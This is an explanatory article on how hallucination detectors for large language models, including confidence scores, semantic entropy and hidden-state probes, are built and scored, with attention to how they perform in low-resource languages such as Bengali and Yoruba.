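# Detecting hallucinations in large language models across languages: what confidence and internal signals can and cannot show

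## What is a hallucination detector, and how is one scored?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from very large amounts of writing, and learns many facts in the process. It also produces false statements, called hallucinations, that are as fluent as its true ones. A hallucination detector is a method that scores each answer by how likely it is to be false. It has no access to the correct answer, so it must use the model's output or numbers inside the model. Researchers built and tested most detectors in English, and a method tuned on English answers may not work on Bengali ones.

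The seat of Irion County, Texas, is Mertzon. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta "What is the capital of Irion County?" in five languages. It answered Mertzon in English and German, but Harbor Beach in Bengali and Albemarle in Hindi. Both wrong answers are plausible names for an American town, so a reader who does not already know the answer has no reason to doubt them.

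### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. "Harbor Beach" is a factual error, because it is false. The other kind contradicts a source the user supplied, or adds something the source does not support. Even a true statement can be an error of this kind, such as "Mertzon" in a summary of an old gazetteer that names a different county seat. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks for both kinds. Harvey LAB-AA checks each piece of legal work against the case documents, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall. Most research on detectors across languages concerns factual errors in short answers.

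Someone has to label each answer as right or wrong, and the usual rule for doing so is crude. Datta and colleagues count any answer that does not match the reference as a hallucination. Under that rule, "I do not know" is a hallucination, and so is a correct name with an unexpected spelling. Unexpected spellings are a real risk when a Texan place name has to be written in Bengali script.

AA-Omniscience treats refusals separately, which makes it a better guide to how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in October 2026, replacing questions that had become too easy with new ones, so current figures can't be compared with those from 2025. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial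 or declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

These rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42% and amounts to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. Greater knowledge has made errors rarer, but models still guess when they don't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 67. This implies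 that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it failed to get right.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a question, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these can be words, pieces of words or single characters. A common English word is often one token, while a rare name like Mertzon may take several. Bengali words usually take more tokens than English ones. The average number of tokens per word is called a language's token fertility. The model then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

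The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. For the Irion County question, the hidden state of the last token before the answer matters most, because the model computes the first token of its answer from it. If the model has linked the county to Mertzon, that hidden state should contain some trace of the link.

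Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, set out the last step. The model multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $z = Wh$, is a list of raw scores called logits, one per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each town name is a single token and that the model chooses among only three. In English the logits might be 4 for Mertzon, 2 for Harbor Beach and 1 for Albemarle. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. In Bengali the logits might be 2, 2.5 and 1. Harbor Beach is then the most likely answer, but at only 55%, and a detector could treat that low probability as a warning. If the Bengali logits were instead 2, 5 and 1, the model would give Harbor Beach, the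 wrong town, a probability of 94%, and the same detector would not flag it. A detector of this type works only to the extent that wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities, and that tendency could differ between languages.

### What a detector outputs

Some detectors use only the model's output: the probabilities just described, a confidence estimate that the model generates, or the agreement among several answers to the same question. Others use the model's hidden states, usually through a probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Both kinds of detector give each answer a single score. Some methods report risk and others confidence, which differ only in sign. Below, a high score means the answer is probably correct.

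To act on the score, a developer picks a threshold. In the scheme that Xia and colleagues describe, an answer that reaches the threshold goes to the user, and otherwise the system replies "I do not know". Take six invented answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | no |
| 6 | 0.50 | no |

A threshold of 0.80 lets through answers 1 to 3, one of which is false, and withholds answer 4, which is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.88 blocks the false answer but still withholds answer 4. Lowering it to 0.65 lets through answer 4 but also the false answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a needless refusal, which differs between a quiz app and a clinic. Researchers therefore prefer to compare detectors using a measure that does not depend on the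 threshold.

### Ranking: AUROC

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of correct answers that pass it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

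The table has three correct answers and three wrong ones, so there are nine pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Answers 1 and 2 each score higher than all three wrong answers, which accounts for six pairs. Answer 4, at 0.70, scores higher than answers 5 and 6 but lower than answer 3. The correct answer therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 89%. A perfect ranking would get 100%, and random scores get 50% on average.

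AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, so a detector doesn't score higher simply because errors are common. Suppose a model is wrong on 90% of questions in some language. A detector that flags every answer is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 50% because it gives every answer the same score. Datta and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason. This is important when comparing languages, because the share of wrong answers can vary widely between them.

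### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

AUROC looks only at the order of the scores. A user who reads "90% sure" next to an answer needs something more, namely that such answers turn out right about 90% of the time. This property is calibration, and the most common measure of it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

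$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Zhou and colleagues use ten groups, but two are enough for six answers. The three most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.90, and two of them are correct, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23. The other three have an average confidence of 0.60, and one is correct, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25, or 25%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the scores are overconfident. The ECE would be the same if they were underconfident by the same amount, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

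The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It treats a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome. Lower is better. Answer 1 adds only (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum. Answer 3, a confident error, adds 0.85² = 0.7225, about half of the total. The average over all six is 0.239. Since poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the Brier score, a bad value does not tell a researcher which of the two is at fault.

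### Why the two can disagree

Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence in the table leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 89%. But the top group's average confidence is now 0.65, against an accuracy of 0.67, and the bottom group's is 0.35, against 0.33. The ECE falls from 25% to under 2%, and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.177. The original scores ranked well but were badly calibrated, and subtracting a constant corrected the calibration.

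The opposite failure is harder to fix. If all six answers are given a confidence of 0.50, the ECE is zero because half of them are correct, but the AUROC is 50%, so the scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The Brier score is 0.250, only slightly worse than the 0.239 of the original scores, even though those ranked eight of the nine pairs correctly.

Real models can also do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Zhou and colleagues measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For Aya, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, confidence in English had an AUROC of 74.7% and an ECE of 20.7%. For Meta's LLaMA3 in Yoruba, a West African language, the AUROC was only 58.0%, but the ECE was 8.2%. LLaMA3 in Yoruba was much better calibrated, but its accuracy was 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected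 from guessing among four options. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so the model's average confidence must have been within about eight points of 27.4%. It was unsure on nearly every question, which matched its low accuracy, and its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Anyone who claims that confidence "fails" in some language should therefore say whether it fails at ranking or as a probability. Suppose the six answers in the table were in English, and the same answers in Bengali got scores 0.25 lower. The AUROC would be 89% in both languages, but a system using a threshold of 0.80, set in English, would refuse every question in Bengali. A separate threshold or correction for Bengali would fix this, but setting one requires Bengali answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong.

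### High- and low-resource languages

Such labelled answers are scarcest in low-resource languages, those with little text in a model's training data, such as Amharic or Yoruba. English and German are high-resource languages. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Datta and colleagues class Bengali and Urdu as resource-poor, though they describe all five languages in their study as widely spoken.

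Developers often do not publish what their training data contains, so outsiders have to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues had no access to LLaMA3's exact data, so they used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This is a reasonable but rough estimate. Their 2025 snapshot is newer than LLaMA3. A count of web pages also leaves out books and does not reflect how a developer filters the data or gives extra weight to some languages. This method also gives a language the same level for every model, even though the training text of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 covered 29 languages and that of its successor, Qwen3, covered 119.

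The line between high- and low-resource languages is also loose. Datta and colleagues name only Bengali and Urdu as resource-poor when they describe their data, but they also count Hindi as low-resource when they present the Irion County example. An average over "low-resource languages" can therefore change depending on which languages are included, which is a reason to prefer results for each language separately, or plotted against a continuous measure such as page share.

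## How can a model's output reveal that it is unsure?

Detectors that use only a model's output suit languages with few labelled answers, because most of these detectors can produce a score without labels. They depend on the assumption that a model gives a fact it has learned a high probability and repeats it when asked again, but spreads its probability over several candidates when it has not learned the fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", because Messi appears often in training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks will probably be wrong.

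### The probability of the answer

The cheapest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Mertzon" into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95. The answer "Mertzon" has a probability of 0.57. If the model instead writes "The county seat is Mertzon", with a probability of 0.90 for each of the four extra tokens, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.37. The longer answer makes the same claim but scores lower because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one.

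Length normalisation is the usual correction. It takes the average log-probability per token instead of the sum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so a low perplexity means high confidence. Converted back to a probability, the average is 0.75 per token for the short answer and 0.85 for the long one. The longer wording now looks more certain because its four easy tokens raise the average. Manakul and colleagues also tried using only the least likely token, which here gives 0.60 for both answers. All of these scores depend on how a tokenizer splits a name, which differs between languages.

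Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use length normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Longer answers are sometimes more likely to be wrong, and normalising then removes useful information. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets and included answer length as a crude baseline. Length alone ranked in the top three in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for perplexity.

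Token entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose as well:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<i}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a detector takes the average or maximum entropy across the answer's tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For the three invented sets of logits for Irion County, entropy is 0.52 in English, where Mertzon had 84%, and 0.95 in the Bengali case where Harbor Beach led with 55%. It is only 0.27 in the case where Harbor Beach had 94%.

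Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on 238 short biographies and other Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. Token probability identified the false sentences clearly better than chance and better than entropy, although the entropy scores used only the five most likely tokens at each position.

### Asking the model about its answer

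A developer can also put the answer back into the prompt and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the resulting score P(True). The model does not have to write anything, since the score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, use a version with "yes" and "no":

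$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by first showing the model several other answers it had produced to the same question, so that it could compare the candidate with them. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt also helped, though it improved calibration much more than AUROC. This stronger version of P(True) therefore needs some labelled data. Farquhar and colleagues used up to 20 labelled examples.

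An even simpler method is verbalised confidence, in which the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Xia and colleagues describe variants that ask for words instead of numbers, or for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. The method works with any chatbot, but the numbers may not behave like probabilities. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a known fault in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, gives a different answer with 95% confidence.

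The confidence levels that models state are usually too high, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. This training also distorts token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models seemed badly calibrated after it, but that rescaling the logits by a single constant corrected much of the miscalibration on several tests.

### Comparing repeated answers

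A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it draws tokens according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. When answers are short, the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one is a usable confidence score.

Longer texts need a finer comparison, which SelfCheckGPT provides. The model writes its main response at temperature 0, then 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. A second model takes each sentence of the main response and checks it against each of the 20 samples. In one variant the checker is an entailment classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, and the score for sentence $r_i$ is the average probability of contradiction over the $N$ samples $S^n$:

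$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

In another variant, a large language model checks whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the answer is "yes" for 15 of 20 samples and "no" for the other five, the score is 0.25. A high score suggests a hallucination.

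On the GPT-3 articles, SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences considerably better than the token probabilities did, and it needs only the generated text. But it takes a lot of computation. Checking an article of average length, eight sentences, means generating 20 more articles and comparing each sentence with each of them, for 160 comparisons. It also needs a capable model to make the comparisons, because weaker models, including an early version of LLaMA, could not do so from a prompt.

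### Semantic entropy

Entropy can also be computed over whole answers, but then "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different outcomes, and a model that varies its wording looks unsure of its facts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. An entailment classifier or a large language model decides this.
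3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It estimates $P(c \mid x)$ as the share of samples that fall into group $c$ and performs about as well.

Suppose a model gives five answers to the question about Irion County:

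| Sample | Answer | Correct group | Faulty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mertzon | A | A |
| 2 | It's Mertzon. | A | A |
| 3 | Mertzon, Texas | A | A |
| 4 | The seat of Irion County is the town of Mertzon. | A | C |
| 5 | Harbor Beach | B | B |

With correct grouping, four answers are in group A and one is in group B. The discrete semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50. If the classifier fails to match the long sentence in sample 4 with the short answers and puts it in its own group, the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy rises to 0.95. The entropy would be the same if sample 4 had been "Albemarle". The score alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is a paraphrase or a real disagreement, and a system that withholds answers when the entropy is above 0.70 would now withhold a correct one.

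Entailment classifiers do make this mistake. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested them on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity was only 0.29, where 1 means the same. Kuhn and colleagues had checked 300 of their own cases by hand and found the grouping right in 93% to 96%, so the problem depends heavily on how much the wording varies. It still affects overall performance. Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison model to recognise answers that state the same fact, then used it in existing methods. The best variant reached a mean AUROC of 76%, against 68% for the strongest method with the usual tools. The standard classifier learned from English sentence pairs, so it may group Amharic answers less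 reliably.

Sometimes it is unclear which answers belong in the same group. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, which the model sometimes answered with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Even so, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 79% in their main test, which covered 30 combinations of models and English datasets, against 70% for P(True) and 69% for entropy over ungrouped answers. Such rankings depend partly on how researchers decide which answers are correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that picking a convenient rule for marking answers could raise the share of cases in which perplexity ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 44%. Under their more careful marking, semantic entropy with length normalisation ranked in the top three most often,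 in 56% of cases, so its advantage does not seem to come from a lucky choice of rule.

### What each method needs

The methods a developer can use often depend on what the model's provider makes available, and some commercial services return only text. Farquhar and colleagues needed the discrete version of semantic entropy for GPT-4 because its token probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments.

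| Method | What it needs from the model | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens, or at least the likeliest | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "true" and "false" | One short query, plus samples in the stronger version |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | A few tokens |
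| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 samples and a check of every sentence against each |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or only text in the discrete version | About ten samples, and up to 45 pairs to compare |

On short questions, Podolak and Verma found that an answer with a verbalised confidence took about 15 tokens, while semantic entropy with ten samples took about 218. Comparing the sampled answers adds less computation than one might expect from the number of pairs, because entailment classifiers are small and a new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing group.

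### Errors the model is sure of

All these methods detect uncertainty, but a model can give a wrong answer without being uncertain. If all five samples in the table had been "Harbor Beach", the semantic entropy would have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limit their aim to detecting what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text will instead repeat it every time.

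TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions that invite such misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare output confidence with probes of the hidden states in four models. For Qwen2-7B, the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.58 for semantic entropy, 0.64 for P(True) and 0.94 for a probe. Across the four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60 and the probes between 0.80 and 0.94. The hidden states contained information about which answers were correct, but the output scores barely reflected it.

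The design of the test accounts for part of that gap. The probes judged correct and incorrect answers supplied by the dataset, two per question, rather than answers the models wrote. Semantic entropy in its usual form gives each question a single score, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which may explain some of its poor result. The probes' large advantage also appeared only on questions about misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, P(True) for the same Qwen model reached 0.93 to 0.95, about level with a simple detector that used hidden states.

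In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer, as opposed to errors that come from a learned misconception. They kept only questions that a model got right in all six attempts, then asked them again in two other settings. In one, the user writes like a child who wants help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob answers a classmate's questions in a hard test. They then counted how many of the resulting errors had a certainty above a threshold that they had chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones.

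Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Tuning models to follow instructions made this worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion. The confident errors also overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

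The test student, Bob, is a questionable case because the prompt describes him as the weaker of two students, so a confident wrong answer may be a good prediction of what he would say. The effect also appeared in the child setting, which doesn't have this problem. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether these models held the right answer by adding a vector to their hidden states to push them towards factual answers. This removed up to 22% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and less than 8% of errors on questions for which it had never produced the right answer. In that study, 9% to 43% of the first kind of error were highly certain. None of these percentages is a share of all hallucinations, because both studies deliberately selected questions that the models could answer.

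### What reasoning does to confidence

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The probability of the answer then mostly measures whether it matches the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the county seat must be Harbor Beach", the tokens of "Harbor Beach" are almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Welch and colleagues measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of right above wrong answers and about 0 for a random one. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on visual mathematics problems:

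| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Ranking by sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As the model became more accurate, the probability of its answer became useless for finding its remaining errors. Agreement between samples became better at finding them, because each sample contains a new chain of thought that can reach a different conclusion. But on a task of identifying cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not help accuracy, the score for agreement under prompting fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

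To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took chains of thought that mentioned the final answer, replaced each mention with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same answer. On general-knowledge questions about images, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's score of 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The mentions of the answer therefore caused most of the drop in the score. This mechanism does not depend on images, so text-only models probably have the same problem, but the experiment did not test any.

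A model's stated confidence can become more informative when it reasons first. Podolak and Verma gave 270 text questions to a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and controlled how long it reasoned. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 56%, barely above guessing. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 72%, compared with 88% for semantic entropy with similar compute. On factual questions alone, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 66% to 84% although accuracy hardly changed, so the gain there came from identifying doubtful answers better. Calibration remained poor even with longer reasoning, with an average confidence of about 80% in wrong answers.

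Podolak and Verma conclude that a model's stated confidence only summarises the alternatives it generated while reasoning, and that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence to report. Their evidence is that a separate model could reconstruct similar confidence values from the chain of thought alone. But the probe results of Cho and colleagues show that hidden states can contain a good deal of information about correctness. Both findings fit the narrower conclusion that models may have this information but not use it when they state their confidence.

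### The case for confidence scores

Defenders of these methods reply that many hallucinations are guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. Training and most benchmarks reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty, so a model produces a plausible answer even when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis measured high rates of guessing in current models, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, the uncertainty exists before the model answers, and a detector only has to recover it.

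Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds of error in practice, because semantic entropy, which can detect only those errors, outperformed a probe (a classifier trained on hidden states), which could in principle detect other kinds too. This comparison is limited evidence because the probe used only the final hidden state and had 400 training examples per dataset. In the larger models that Cho and colleagues studied, the best layer for a probe was usually about half to three-quarters of the way through the network. A better probe might have outperformed semantic entropy, which would have suggested that a larger share of errors are confident ones.

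The direct evidence still supports the defenders of output scores on ordinary questions. The scores did well on these questions in both groups' tests, and even among the errors that Simhi and colleagues selected, 60% to 90% fell below the certainty threshold. A system that withholds low-confidence answers will therefore prevent many errors, but it will also withhold some correct answers. It will miss misconceptions that the model repeats consistently, even if it takes more samples.

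## What can be read from inside the model, and what does a single layer miss?

A probe may detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, because the hidden states that produce the error can still differ from those that produce a correct answer. Probing requires access to these hidden states, so most of this research uses models with public weights, such as Llama and Mistral.

Hidden states may carry some information about whether a statement is true, because this information helps a model predict what comes next, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is likely to say that people once believed this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to be about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*,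 reproduced the effect in a toy model with one layer. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Its hidden states began to separate true from false only much later, and its predictions then improved.

### Building a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, build a probe in four steps:

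1. Ask the model many questions with known answers and save its replies.
2. Compare each reply with the reference and label it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. "Mertzon" gets a 1 and "Harbor Beach" a 0. Refusals are left out.
3. Store the hidden state $h$ of each reply at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from $h$, then test it on other questions.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It gives each number in the hidden state a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

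$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. A hidden state often has thousands of numbers, so a classifier trained on a few hundred examples could fit noise. A penalty on large weights limits this risk.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe. It takes the average hidden state of the correct examples, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the incorrect ones, $\mu^-$:

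$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top (h - \bar{h})\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state across all the examples. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 2) for an equal number of wrong ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, −1) and $\bar{h}$ is (2, 1.5). A new answer with hidden state (2.5, 1) gets a total of 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of being correct.

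Logistic regression can find a misleading direction when another feature, such as the topic, overlaps with truth in the hidden states. It adjusts its weights to cancel that feature, which helps separate the training examples but moves the weights away from the direction that represents truth. To test which direction affects the model's behaviour, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling those statements true. A score of 100% means that the model treated them like true statements. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 77% and the logistic one 13% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they scored 58% and 55%.

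Estimating an average also takes few examples. Cho and colleagues reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, then scored answers by their distance from the two averages. On GPT-2, they reached 90% of their full-data AUROC with 25 labelled examples. On Qwen2-7B, averages and logistic regression performed about equally well with up to 100 examples, and averages were slightly better with 200 or more.

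### The main methods

Azaria and Mitchell built a probe called SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), a small neural network that takes as input the hidden state of a statement's last token. They collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing OPT a few solved examples and asking it directly whether a statement was true gave 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the probe's accuracy fell to 64%. It had rated too many plausible sentences as true, and raising the threshold for that rating increased accuracy to 71%.

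Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token to read. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The model became more likely to answer "TRUE" when they replaced states at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model forms its reply. They chose the end of the statement because information about the whole claim collects there. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they read layer 15 at the full stop.

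Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, did without labels. Their EigenScore compares repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, but it compares hidden states instead of text and so needs no entailment classifier. The model gives ten answers, and the method takes the last token's hidden state from the middle layer for each. It then computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how similar the $K$ = 10 vectors are to each other:

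$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, and $\alpha$ = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. For two answers, each with a variance of 1, the score is about 0 if their vectors are unrelated and −3.1 if they are identical. A high score therefore means that the answers disagree and a hallucination is likely. For LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 80% on questions about a passage, compared with 75% for comparing the answers' wording. On trivia questions with answers of one or two words, it was no better than perplexity. Chen and colleagues also capped extreme values in the second-to-last layer to catch errors that the model repeats, but this added less than two points.

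EigenScore still requires ten answers for every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) needed multiple answers only during training. They computed semantic entropy from ten samples per training question, labelled it high or low, and trained a logistic probe to predict the label from the hidden state of a single answer. They tried every layer at two tokens, the last of the question and the last of the answer. Even the question's last token predicted semantic entropy well, so a system could decline a question before generating anything. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage that contained the answer, its accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe correctly predicted lower entropy, although it had been trained without such passages. These probes need no correct answers for training, but because they estimate uncertainty, they miss confident errors,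 as semantic entropy does.

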